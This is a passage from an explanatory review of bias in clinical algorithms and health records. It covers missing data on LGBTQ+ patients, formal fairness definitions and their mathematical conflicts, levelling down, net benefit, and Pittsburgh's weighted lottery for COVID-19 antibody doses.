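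In May 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using it because the state had not given the public adequate notice, according to the Associated Press (2018). The ruling did not decide how much care anyone needed. In a later case about cuts in the same programme, the state agreed to pay $460,000 and change its practices, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

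The Arkansas formula is hard to assess under any definition of bias that compares poor patients with richer ones, because everyone it affected had a low income. An auditor could not calculate separate error rates for rich and poor. The formula would pass a counterfactual audit, because adding "low-income" to someone's file would change nothing. An auditor could compare people with more and less severe disabilities, but that would test for a different kind of bias. Even that comparison might show nothing wrong if the formula had cut everyone's hours by the same proportion.

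It is fair to object that this was a cut in public spending and that "bias" is the wrong word for it. But poverty is still part of the explanation, because a state can impose such a cut far more easily on people who depend on Medicaid than on people who can pay for their own carers. Applying the cut to everyone in the programme also doesn't make it less harmful to someone who can no longer get out of bed until noon.

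Judging the formula therefore requires checking whether people get enough hours, for example by measuring how long it takes to wash, dress and feed a particular person and comparing that with the hours allotted. Comparing the new hours with those the nurses used to assign is a reasonable start, but the nurses may have given some people too many hours and others too few. Outsiders could not make even that comparison across the whole programme because, according to Legal Aid, the state had released no data on which kinds of people had gained or lost hours.

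## Patients whose sexual orientation or gender identity is not recorded

An auditor who wants to compare a tool's errors between groups usually doesn't know which patients are gay, bisexual or transgender. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) calls sexual orientation and gender identity unobserved characteristics, meaning they are often missing from the data, unknown, or impossible to measure with fixed categories.

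Suppose 1,000 patients need urgent care, 50 of them are gay, lesbian or bisexual, and a tool misses 200 of the 1,000. The overall false negative rate is 20%. If the hospital does not know who the 50 are, the rate for that group could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone the tool missed is straight, to 100%, if it missed all 50. Adding more patients would not narrow that range.

Bias by income is easier to study than bias by sexual orientation, because addresses and insurance types provide a rough proxy for income in millions of real records. Orientation has no comparable proxy, so most of the evidence on sexual minorities comes from cases that researchers invented or edited. Those studies show what an LLM does when a patient is identified as gay, but in many hospitals the record doesn't mention orientation.

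### How much the records contain

Three studies counted how many patients had an entry:

| Records | Sexual orientation | Gender identity |
|---|---|---|
| 49,314 patients with unplanned hospital visits in 2020 | 19% | 24% |
| Clinic patients | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Mental health patients in south London | 4% | no specific field |

The hospital figures come from *Implementation of Gender Identity and Assigned Sex at Birth Data Collection*, the clinic figures from *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records*, and the London figure from *Development of a natural language-processing application for LGBTQ+ status* (Heslin, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025). The clinics had recorded an occupation for 47.2% of patients, so staff did ask patients for some personal details.

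Patients' gender identity can go unrecorded even when the software has a field for it. In 2016, US agencies announced that certified record software would have to include such a field, but *Interviews with Patients and Providers on Transgender and Gender Nonconforming Health Data* explains that providers did not have to use it. Errors also matter more when a group is small, and the 2020 hospital data included only about 100 transgender or non-binary patients. Nine patients had contradictory entries for legal sex, sex at birth and gender identity that suggested they might be transgender, and a manual check found that six of them were not.

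Patients whose orientation or gender identity is not recorded are unlikely to be a random sample. Saunders (2024), in *Using Routine Data to Improve Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, and Transgender Health*, points out that staff are reluctant to ask and that answering means coming out to a care provider. *Towards Best-Practice Healthcare for Transgender Patients*, a study of general practices in the UK, would have missed transgender people who did not want medical treatment, used unregulated hormones or relied on private clinics. In a 2022 survey cited by the Williams Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, 24% of transgender respondents had not seen a healthcare provider in the past year because they expected mistreatment. A model may underestimate the risk of people who avoid care, and an audit is least likely to identify these same people. An audit of known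 LGBTQ+ patients may therefore understate the real gap.

The X-ray, readmission and dementia studies reported error rates by characteristics such as sex, race or income, but not by orientation. A suicide-risk model is an obvious candidate for an audit by orientation, because LGBTQ patients at Geisinger went to the emergency department with suicidal thoughts much more often than other patients. But a hospital may have too few patients with a recorded orientation to measure the model's errors precisely. In the 2020 hospital data, 9,452 patients had an entry for orientation. If 5% of them were lesbian, gay or bisexual, that would be about 473 people, and at Geisinger's rate of 2.7%, about 13 of them would have such a visit within about five years. If a model missed four of the 13, its false negative rate would be 31%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 61%, so the hospital could not tell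 whether the model was good or dangerous for these patients.

### US federal collection in 2025 and 2026

The US government has been collecting less of this information. In February 2025, according to KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients' Sexual Orientation*, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services removed questions on orientation and gender identity from Medicare enrolment forms. The Department of Health and Human Services also decided not to enforce rules, due to apply by January 2026, on recording both in health records. Providers can still ask.

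In June 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which funds community health centres, dropped sexual orientation and gender identity from the data that the centres must report each year. HRSA's *Final Uniform Data System Changes for Calendar Year 2025* (2025) gives alignment "with Administration priorities" as the reason. These centres treat more than 31 million people, many of them poor, so the change affects data on people who are both poor and LGBTQ+.

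ONC, the HHS office that sets standards for health software, has also revised its national standard for exchanging patient data. *United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI)* lists sex, sexual orientation and gender identity among the items that version 3.1 removed or updated, in line with Executive Order 14168. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), ONC proposed in December 2025 to also remove sexual orientation, gender identity, pronouns and "name to use" from its certification requirements. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the October 2026 final rule keeps most of the proposal's core objectives but is much less sweeping.

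Scholars at the Williams Institute objected to the HRSA change. They cited a project in which health centres collected more of this data and also ran a programme to improve care. HIV screening of LGBT patients then rose by 132% and syphilis screening by 87%. The programme may explain much of the increase, but staff could hardly have aimed it at LGBT patients without knowing which patients were LGBT.

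Federal surveys are also dropping questions about sexual orientation and gender identity. In The Advocate's *LGBTQ+ people are everywhere. Trump is cutting the data that shows it* (2026), Andrew Flores, a scholar at the institute, says the cuts amount to "nearly a decade of information", because a later government would need years to rebuild comparable data. Surveys also provide the population figures used to estimate how many LGBTQ+ patients are not identified in hospital records. Those figures are uncertain, with recent estimates of the LGBTQ+ share of US adults ranging from 5.5% to 12%.

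In the UK, by contrast, Saunders describes a decade of substantial improvement, which she attributes partly to the Equality Act 2010. The 2021 census included voluntary questions on sexual orientation and transgender status.

### Fairness without group labels

Tomasev and colleagues argue that standard group comparisons are poorly suited to LGBTQ+ people, and they review methods that do not require data on who belongs to the group. They propose directions for research but do not test the methods on patients.

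One option is individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Defining "similar" without the missing characteristic is difficult, because a gay man who has avoided doctors for years will look healthier in his medical records than a straight man with the same illness.

Another option is to protect whichever group does worst, without knowing which group that is. In the example of 1,000 patients in need, suppose the hospital wants a guarantee that the tool misses no more than 20% of any group of 50. All the missed patients might belong to the same group, so the tool could miss at most 10 people in total, instead of 200. Few tools could manage that without flagging almost everyone. Some versions of the method make the goal more realistic by considering only groups that a computer could pick out from the available data, but they don't protect patients whose data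 contain no trace of their orientation.

An auditor can also ask patients directly instead of relying on medical records. Saunders cites an evaluation of telephone triage in English general practice that used the GP Patient Survey, which collects about 700,000 responses and asks about sexual orientation. Among patients of the same practice, the evaluation found no evidence that telephone triage affected access to care differently for lesbian, gay and bisexual adults than for others. This is reassuring, and it is some of the most direct evidence on triage and sexual minorities that doesn't rely on invented cases. But the evaluation studied a way of organising appointments, not software that scores patients, and a survey about access cannot show whether any diagnoses were missed.

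### Models that predict HIV infection

Gay and bisexual men are among the main patients HIV-prevention models need to find. Doctors often don't ask the questions that would show who might benefit from pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that prevents HIV infection. Earlier scoring tools relied on patients' answers about sex and drug use. *A Review of HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Streamlining Strategies* notes that these tools existed only for men who have sex with men and people who inject drugs, and that some worked less well for Black men who have sex with men.

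In 2019, teams led by Julia Marcus and Douglas Krakower published models that used health records to predict HIV cases. Tomasev and colleagues report that Marcus's model identified 38.6% of future cases overall, including 46.4% of those among men and none of those among women. These percentages imply that about one case in six was a woman, so the overall figure hides the model's complete failure for a sizeable group. A rate of exactly zero often comes from a small number of cases, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. Women whom the model misses may never hear about PrEP from their doctors.

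A likely reason is that the record lacks the information the model needs. According to *Development of a predictive model for identifying women vulnerable to HIV*, women often qualify for PrEP because of their partners' behaviour, which they may not know about. That study built a separate model for women in Chicago. A later team did the same in *Development of an electronic health record-based Human Immunodeficiency Virus (HIV) risk prediction*, which reports that women make up 20% of new US diagnoses but only 7% of PrEP users. These models are also entering routine care. *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis* (Romero, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) evaluated one in clinical use in Dallas.

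Researchers could discover the failure for women because every record has a sex field. A similar failure for men who have not told their doctor that they have sex with men would be much harder to detect. Such a failure is plausible because a doctor who knows is more likely to order tests for sexually transmitted infections, and a model that counts those tests would then give higher scores to men who have told their doctor than to men who have not.

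### Stigmatising language in notes

A patient's gender identity can affect a tool even when no field records it, because it can influence what staff write in their notes. For *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) searched 331,794 notes from a Boston hospital for words such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" and found 377 candidate notes. After reading these, they compared 366 notes about gender-expansive patients (their term for transgender, non-binary and similar identities) with 388 notes about other patients.

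A note counted as stigmatising if at least one phrase questioned the patient's credibility, blamed the patient for not following treatment, or described their behaviour negatively, such as "knocked over some soda to get their attention". Misgendering, which means using pronouns or other words that contradict the patient's stated gender, also counted. Of the notes about gender-expansive patients, 62.3% were stigmatising, compared with 25.5% of the notes about other patients. Without misgendering, the figure for gender-expansive patients fell to 41.8%. After adjustment for age, race and language, the odds of a note about them being stigmatising were still 2.12 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 2.91).

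The adjustment did not include the reason for the hospital stay. Phrases like "Pt agitated" and "medication non-compliance" counted as stigmatising, and both are more likely in notes about a psychiatric crisis. At Geisinger, mental health accounted for a much larger share of emergency visits among transgender adults than among controls, so some of the gap may reflect why patients were in hospital. Staff may also be more likely to mention gender identity in psychiatric notes, which would make the keyword search more likely to select those notes. The reason for the stay does not explain the misgendering, which appeared in 152 of the 366 notes.

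Huang and colleagues found that stigmatising sentences can change LLMs' decisions, so an LLM reading real notes might treat transgender patients differently because of how staff had described them. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues tested this. A counterfactual audit that inserted "transgender" into a neutrally worded case would not detect this bias, because the harm would come from the wording of the rest of the note.

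Software that finds stigmatising language could help hospitals correct it, but its error rates can also differ between groups of patients. The false positive rate of the best detector in the Boston study differed by about 16 percentage points between the two groups. Using a separate threshold for each group cut the gap to about 7 points. Both figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 28 non-stigmatising notes about gender-expansive patients, so classifying one of those notes differently would change their false positive rate by nearly 4 points.

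### One field for sex

Many risk scores and laboratory formulas need the patient's sex, and software usually takes it from a single field. Editing that field can change a transgender patient's results even if the patient's condition is the same.

Laboratories, for example, estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and a widely used 2021 formula also includes age and sex. For a 40-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, the formula gives 78 if the patient is recorded as male and 59 if recorded as female. A value that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. The formula includes sex largely because men have more muscle on average. A transgender man who has taken testosterone for years may be closer to the male average, while one who started last month is probably closer to the female average. Neither setting is right for both patients,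 and an allocation tool that counts chronic illnesses would include the resulting error in its score.

Saunders adds that developers left transgender adults out of the data behind some risk scores, and that it is unclear how to apply a score with two sex categories to these patients. As a result, they could receive too much or too little treatment. One partial solution is a field called "sex parameter for clinical use", which lets a clinician indicate which sex's reference values suit a particular purpose. The US proposal of December 2025 would have dropped this field from the certification requirements. According to Trinity Health (2026), a hospital group that opposed the change, the proposal also allowed only a female or a male code for sex.

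Recording sex and gender in a single field also weakens audits by sex. The field contains sex at birth for some transgender patients and current gender for others, so Xue and colleagues left it out of their analysis. An audit that compares men with women will include transgender patients in both groups, where they are too few to affect either error rate.

### Finding LGBTQ+ patients in free text

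Clinicians often write about a patient's life in notes and letters even when they leave the fields for sexual orientation and gender identity empty. Heslin and colleagues used this text to identify LGBTQ+ patients of a large mental health provider in south London. They had two people label 10,000 short extracts around words such as "bisexual" by whether each showed that the patient was LGBTQ+, and a third person settled disagreements. They then trained BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, to do the same labelling.

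On 2,000 extracts kept for testing, the model was correct for 95% of those it marked as LGBTQ+, and it found 93% of those it should have marked. In a later check of 100 sentences from the whole database, its accuracy was 84%. Typical mistakes came from phrases like "brother bullied for being gay" and "peers calling him gay". The model found a positive mention for 22,369 of about 497,000 people, or 4.5%, and for 9.7% of those under the provider's care on one day in 2019.

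These accuracy figures are for pieces of text, not people. One positive mention put a patient in the LGBTQ+ group, so a straight patient with a long record had more chances of a false match than one with a short record. The notes can also be wrong. *When algorithms infer gender* cites a study in which 22.6% of discharge letters misgendered the patient or used a former name, and describes a clinician who confused "trans female" with "trans male".

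The London labels could still support a useful audit. If 10% of patients are LGBTQ+ and the software finds half of them, the comparison group would be about 5% LGBTQ+, which would hardly distort its error rate. A larger problem is that the patients it finds may be unusual, since they are the ones whose orientation or gender identity came up in treatment. The software also puts all LGBTQ+ patients in one category, which would blur differences among them. For example, Heslin and colleagues cite research in which psychological therapy in London worked less well for lesbian and bisexual women than for heterosexual women, while men's results did not differ by orientation.

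### The risk of identifying patients

The case that auditors face a real dilemma has three premises:

1. Nobody can measure a tool's error rates for LGBTQ+ patients without knowing who some of them are.
2. Holding that information exposes patients to harm if the wrong people see it.
3. Inferring it from text avoids having to ask, but it mislabels some patients and may reveal others who chose not to tell.

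If all three hold, every way of checking whether a tool harms these patients puts some of them at risk.

Measuring a triage tool's error rates for sexual and gender minorities requires knowing which patients belong to these groups, but the hospital that runs the tool does not need this information. A separate research body could hold patients' voluntary answers, link them to the tool's scores and publish only the error rates. Small groups would still be hard to protect, because a rate based on three people in one town may identify them.

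The second premise depends heavily on where patients live. Tomasev and colleagues list consequences that range from lost jobs and higher insurance premiums to prosecution and violence in some countries. Patients also can't know who will be able to see their records in ten years. This is a good reason to make the question voluntary, though the people with the most to fear will then be the most likely to leave it blank.

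As for the third, Tomasev and colleagues warn that such models may also identify patients who have not come out to their healthcare provider. The London study limited this danger by using de-identified records, excluding patients who had opted out, and getting approval from a committee chaired by a patient, although it did not ask each patient for consent. The same software would be much riskier if a hospital ran it on live records and showed the result to staff. A receptionist could then learn that a patient was gay, or wrongly believe it because his classmates had once called him that. Calculating an error rate does not require showing the label to anyone involved in the patient's care.

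## Definitions of fairness and why they conflict

A hospital that knows its tool's error rates for each group still has to decide which differences are unfair. Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of fairness, and the same tool often meets some of them and fails others. In a hypothetical example, a tool decides who is offered a care manager. The help is needed by 100 of 1,000 better-off patients and 200 of 1,000 poorer patients. In each group, the tool misses 20% of the patients who need help and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't.

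| | Better-off | Poorer |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 100 | 200 |
| In need and flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Not in need but flagged | 90 | 80 |
| All flagged | 170 | 240 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 67% |

In the formulas below, A is the patient's group (0 for better-off, 1 for poorer), Y is 1 if the patient is in need, Ŷ is 1 if the tool flags them, and S is the score. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) is the probability that the tool flags a patient, given that the patient is better off.

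### Equal shares flagged

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Demographic parity doesn't use Y, the record of who needed care, so it is still usable when those records are biased. Suppose asthma is equally common in rich and poor children, but poorer families treat more attacks at home. A model trained on clinic records will flag fewer poor children, but error rates calculated from the same records may look equal. A demographic parity check would reveal the gap because it compares the share of children flagged in each group.

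Requiring equal flag rates works badly when one group has more need. A perfect tool would flag 10% of the better-off patients in the table and 20% of the poorer ones, so it would fail this test. To pass with the same total of 410 flags, the hospital would have to flag 205 patients in each group, which takes 35 flags away from the poorer patients. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also object that a tool can pass by picking the right people in one group and the wrong ones in the other, if the rates match.

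### Equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity instead, which gives everyone in need the same chance of being flagged:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity requires a tool to have the same false negative rate in every group. The chest X-ray models that missed more disease in Medicaid patients fail this definition, as they should. But it does not cover errors among people who are not in need. A tool could wrongly send 40% of healthy poor patients for an invasive test, compared with 10% of healthy better-off patients, and still meet the definition if it missed the same share of sick patients in both groups.

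Equalised odds would catch that tool, because it requires both error rates to match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The tool in the table meets this definition, as would any tool that made no errors. Hardt and colleagues favour the definition largely because it lets developers move towards fairness by making the tool more accurate for everyone.

Equal error rates can still be the wrong goal. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 US adults from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. Screening is worthwhile for people whose risk is above about 1.5%. With that threshold for everyone, the false negative rate was 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients, few of whom had a risk near or below the threshold. To bring both rates to 0.7%, doctors would have to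 lower the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a useful test, and a White patient with a 1% risk would take time off work for one that isn't worth having. A group's error rate depends on how its members' risks are spread around the threshold, as well as on how the tool treats them, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality.

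### Flags and scores that mean the same

Predictive parity requires a flag to be equally reliable in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

When positive predictive value is equal across groups, a nurse can act on a flag without considering which group the patient belongs to. This definition reveals the problem with a tool whose flags lead to surgery and are correct for 60% of the better-off patients it flags but only 30% of the poor ones. However, a tool can meet the definition while rarely flagging poor patients in need. If the tool in the table flagged only 34 poorer patients, 16 of them in need, its positive predictive value would be 47% in both groups, but it would miss 92% of the poorer patients in need.

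Calibration within groups applies the same idea to the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) = s, for every score s

When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their diabetes model, Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1.15% actually had diabetes at a rate close to 2%. A calibration check reveals this error, which would leave people without screening they should get.

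Yet calibrated scores can be used to discriminate. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that bases its risk scores only on neighbourhood, ignoring applicants' income and credit history. A rehabilitation centre could similarly score patients by ZIP code and turn away everyone from areas with high readmission rates. If rich and poor patients from the same ZIP code were readmitted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the centre would still turn away a fit patient from a poor area.

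### Why the definitions conflict

The tool in the table has equal error rates and unequal positive predictive values. No adjustment can make all three measures equal while the groups differ in need, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* with a simple identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group in need, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The derivation starts with the patients in need whom the tool flags, who make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV patients who are not in need. Multiplying these two quantities gives the false alarms as a share of the whole group, and dividing that by 1 − p gives the FPR, their share of the patients not in need.

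For the poorer patients, 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, as in the table. Suppose the hospital insists on a positive predictive value of 47% in both groups. If it keeps the false negative rate at 20%, the false positive rate for poorer patients has to rise to 22.5%, which means 180 false alarms instead of 80. If it keeps the false positive rate at 10%, the tool has to miss 64% of the poorer patients in need. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity and predictive parity can both hold, but only if the false positive rates are unequal.

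Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for patients in need, and equal average scores across groups for patients not in need. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of patients in need.

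The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of patients in need and z the average score of the rest. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its share in need, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × z

If x and z are the same in both groups but p differs, both equations can hold only when x = 1 and z = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can nearly hold only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds.

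Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a US score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data that Chouldechova used.

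The conflict is milder when groups differ less in need. At Maryland's readmission rates of 12.7% for low-income patients and 10.6% for others, a tool with the table's error rates would have positive predictive values of 54% and 49%, a gap of 5 points instead of 20. If a hospital finds a gap much larger than the difference in need can explain, it should look for another cause.

The conflict is a moral problem only if each formula describes something patients are owed. Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel usually favor estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, whatever error rates result. This seems right for diabetes screening, where the model predicts the disease itself. It would not have helped with the care-management score trained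 on cost, where accurate cost predictions and a single threshold still passed over sicker Black patients.

### When income causes illness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a way around the conflict. They call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

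X is the information in the person's record, and A←a′ means changing the person's group to a′ and letting everything that depends on it change too. A counterfactual audit does not account for all of those further changes.

Their clearest example is car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of one race, who have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges people of that race, even though it never uses race to set prices. They might have bought a different car and paid less if they were of another race, so the definition correctly classifies the price as unfair.

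Income is much harder to handle because it affects health. A man whose lungs were damaged by twenty years in a damp flat and a dusty job would have had healthy lungs and a low score if he had had more money. A tool that gives him a high score is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though it assesses his health correctly. Kusner and colleagues accept that even a perfect predictor is counterfactually unfair if group membership causes the outcome. Their simplest remedy is to predict only from factors that group membership does not cause, which for income would leave little besides age and genes. The man would then get the same priority as a rich man of the same age and genetic risk whose lungs are healthy.

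That remedy makes more sense for loans, their own example, where a high risk score leads to refusal, and people should not be refused because an unfair world made them poor. In triage, a high score brings help, so ignoring the damage to the man's lungs would harm him again. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the definition is nearly equivalent to flagging equal shares of each group, which in the table takes 35 flags away from poor patients. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

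*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) explains that users of the definition have to choose which change in income to imagine. If the man had received a pay rise last month, his lungs would be the same, so the tool could use his illness and would only have to ignore his current pay. That is a sensible rule for triage, but it would overlook any bias from his thin record. A pay rise last month would not bring back the appointments he missed over the years because he couldn't afford them. If we instead imagine that he had a comfortable childhood, both his record and his lungs would be different.

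Path-specific fairness deals with the two effects separately. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain it with college admissions, where a college might accept the effect of race on how well prepared an applicant is, but not its effect on access to coaching for the test. A hospital could draw two similar paths:

- income → illness → score, which it allows
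- income → missed appointments → sparse record → score, which it blocks

This describes well what went wrong for the woman with diabetes who kept only half her appointments. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar result by requiring equal predictions only when the patient's outcome would also have been the same in the other group. The man with damaged lungs would have been well if he had been rich, so this rule allows his high score.

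Such rules are hard to enforce. Nobody can observe the life a patient would have had under different circumstances, and Pfohl and colleagues say that the assumptions behind their test are untestable. The two paths are also connected, because missed appointments make diabetes worse. According to *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025), blocking effects that run through education or occupation especially harms prediction, because those effects carry useful information.

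More generally, Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that causal fairness rules almost always lead to decisions that are worse for everyone with a stake in them than those under some other policy. In their admissions example, the college ends up with both fewer graduates and less diversity than it could have had. One prominent rule requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, which in an emergency department would mean triaging patients at random. The causal diagram therefore seems more useful for finding where a tool goes wrong than for setting conditions the tool has to meet.

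### Sixty-three metrics

Hospitals have dozens of fairness definitions to choose from. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, screened 820 records and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers, not counting those that require counterfactual predictions. Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care, and only one measured clinical benefit. The review advises against many of the metrics because they lack testing in medicine or clear instructions for use, though it does not count how many have been properly validated.

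It recommends three, each with conditions:

- **Conditional statistical parity** compares the shares flagged among patients who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as their other illnesses.
- **AUROC parity** compares how often the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, and needs a calibration measure beside it.
- **Subgroup net benefit** weighs the patients a tool helps against its false alarms.

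Matos and colleagues advise caution with equal opportunity and predictive parity, and call equalised odds inadvisable despite its wide use. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, another review, lists equal opportunity and equalised odds as the usual choices in clinical prediction. Matos and colleagues object mostly to merging the two error rates in equalised odds into one number, which hides which kind of error differs between groups. They do not object to reporting both rates side by side.

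They also suggest that a metric that ignores outcomes, such as demographic parity, might have exposed the racial bias in the 2019 care-management tool earlier. Plain demographic parity would have made the tool appear to favor Black patients, because they were over-represented among those selected. Conditional demographic parity could have revealed the bias by comparing equally ill patients.

More broadly, they advise setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. They also recommend reporting confidence intervals, which papers on fairness rarely do, and checking performance for people who belong to several groups, such as elderly Black women. What a gap between groups means also depends on how well the model performs in each. A model that ranks patients correctly 90% of the time in one group and 80% in another may be useful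 in both, while at 70% and 60% it may be of little use in either.

### Levelling down

A hospital can close a gap between groups by giving one group worse care. Suppose a cancer-screening tool misses 60 of 200 poorer patients with cancer (30%) and 10 of 100 wealthier ones (10%). If the hospital cancels the flags of 20 wealthier patients with cancer, the tool misses 30% of each group. The tool now satisfies equal opportunity, but 20 more people have an undetected cancer and no poorer patient benefits.

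Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that it results from developers usually looking for the most accurate model that satisfies the fairness rule. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate solution adds flags in the group that does worse and removes them in the group that does better. They found this pattern when they ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits on non-medical data. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate in every group. Developers often report only the gap between groups, so readers cannot see the loss.

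The objection is very strong for screening, where finding one person's cancer takes nothing from anyone else, but weaker when places are limited. If a care-management programme has 170 places and moves 20 of them from better-off patients to poorer patients in equal need, the better-off patients lose and the poorer ones gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do not help the disadvantaged group, so they could accept such a transfer.

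### Floors, net benefit and priority

They propose instead to level up by setting a floor. The hospital might decide that the tool should miss no more than 20% of the cancers in any group, and lower the threshold for poorer patients until it catches 20 more of their cancers. This would also cause more false alarms among those patients. The rule allows the 10-point gap that remains between the groups.

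A related rule, often linked to the philosopher John Rawls, chooses the model that does best for the worst-served group. It protects groups whose poor results an average would hide, but Matos and colleagues warn that one small group with an unusual result can determine the choice. The hospital in the earlier example, with 13 suicidal crises among its lesbian, gay and bisexual patients, could not tell whether those patients were the worst-served group. The rule also gives no weight to outcomes for other groups, so it can permit levelling down.

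Net benefit asks how much good the tool does in each group:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) × w

Sensitivity is 1 − FNR, specificity is 1 − FPR, and w is the odds at the threshold, which represent the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a missed case. With a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9, so nine false alarms are as bad as one missed case. Per 1,000 patients in the table, the tool's net benefit is 80 − 90/9 = 70 for the better-off group and 160 − 80/9 ≈ 151 for the poorer group. The poorer group's net benefit is higher because that group has more need to meet, so the difference is not a sign of unfairness.

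A tool's score for a group is best compared with the scores of other policies for that same group. Flagging everyone would score 0 for the better-off group and 111 for the poorer one, so both groups do better with the tool. Matos and colleagues describe a UK study of diabetes prediction in 477,558 people, in which including ethnicity in the model raised the net benefit for Asian and Black participants. But the calculation relies on recorded need, so, like error rates, it can be misleading when doctors have missed illness.

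All these rules give a poor patient's need the same weight as a rich patient's. A rule that prioritizes the disadvantaged gives the poor patient's need more weight, on the grounds that help matters most to people who are already badly off.

### The Pittsburgh lottery

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a system of 35 hospitals, was promised 450 doses of an antibody drug that helps prevent COVID-19 in people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines. Its health records listed 10,834 patients in the most vulnerable category. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how the medical center chose among them. A committee rejected first-come, first-served allocation and referral by doctors because both would probably have widened existing disparities. Instead, the medical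 center held a lottery and entered patients twice if their neighbourhood scored 80 or more out of 100 on the Area Deprivation Index. It gave homeless patients a score of 100.

People from deprived areas made up 16.6% of those eligible for the lottery and 29.1% of those drawn. Their chance of being drawn was 7.3%, compared with 3.5% for everyone else. The lottery therefore violates demographic parity. It also violates equal opportunity if everyone eligible counts as being in need. Without the extra entries, everyone's chance would have been 4.2%. The reduction for the others was small because they outnumbered the favoured group five to one.

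Whether the lottery was fair depends partly on why a second entry was justified. One reason the hospital gave was that people in deprived areas were more likely to catch COVID-19, because of crowded homes and jobs they could not do remotely. Even someone who rejects priority for the poor could accept this reason, because it is based on greater need. The other reason was to reduce disparities in deaths, which comes closer to priority in the strict sense.

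The factor of two was a judgement and did not come from a measured difference in risk. *Fair Allocation at COVID-19 Mass Vaccination Sites* proposes tying the number of tickets to each ZIP code's risk of death, so that people in an area with 10.7 times the risk would get 11 tickets. *Breaking Barriers* reports that Massachusetts advised its hospitals to reserve 20% of scarce antibody doses for vulnerable populations. In Pittsburgh, that would have given deprived areas about a third of the doses if patients who missed out on the reserve also entered the general draw.

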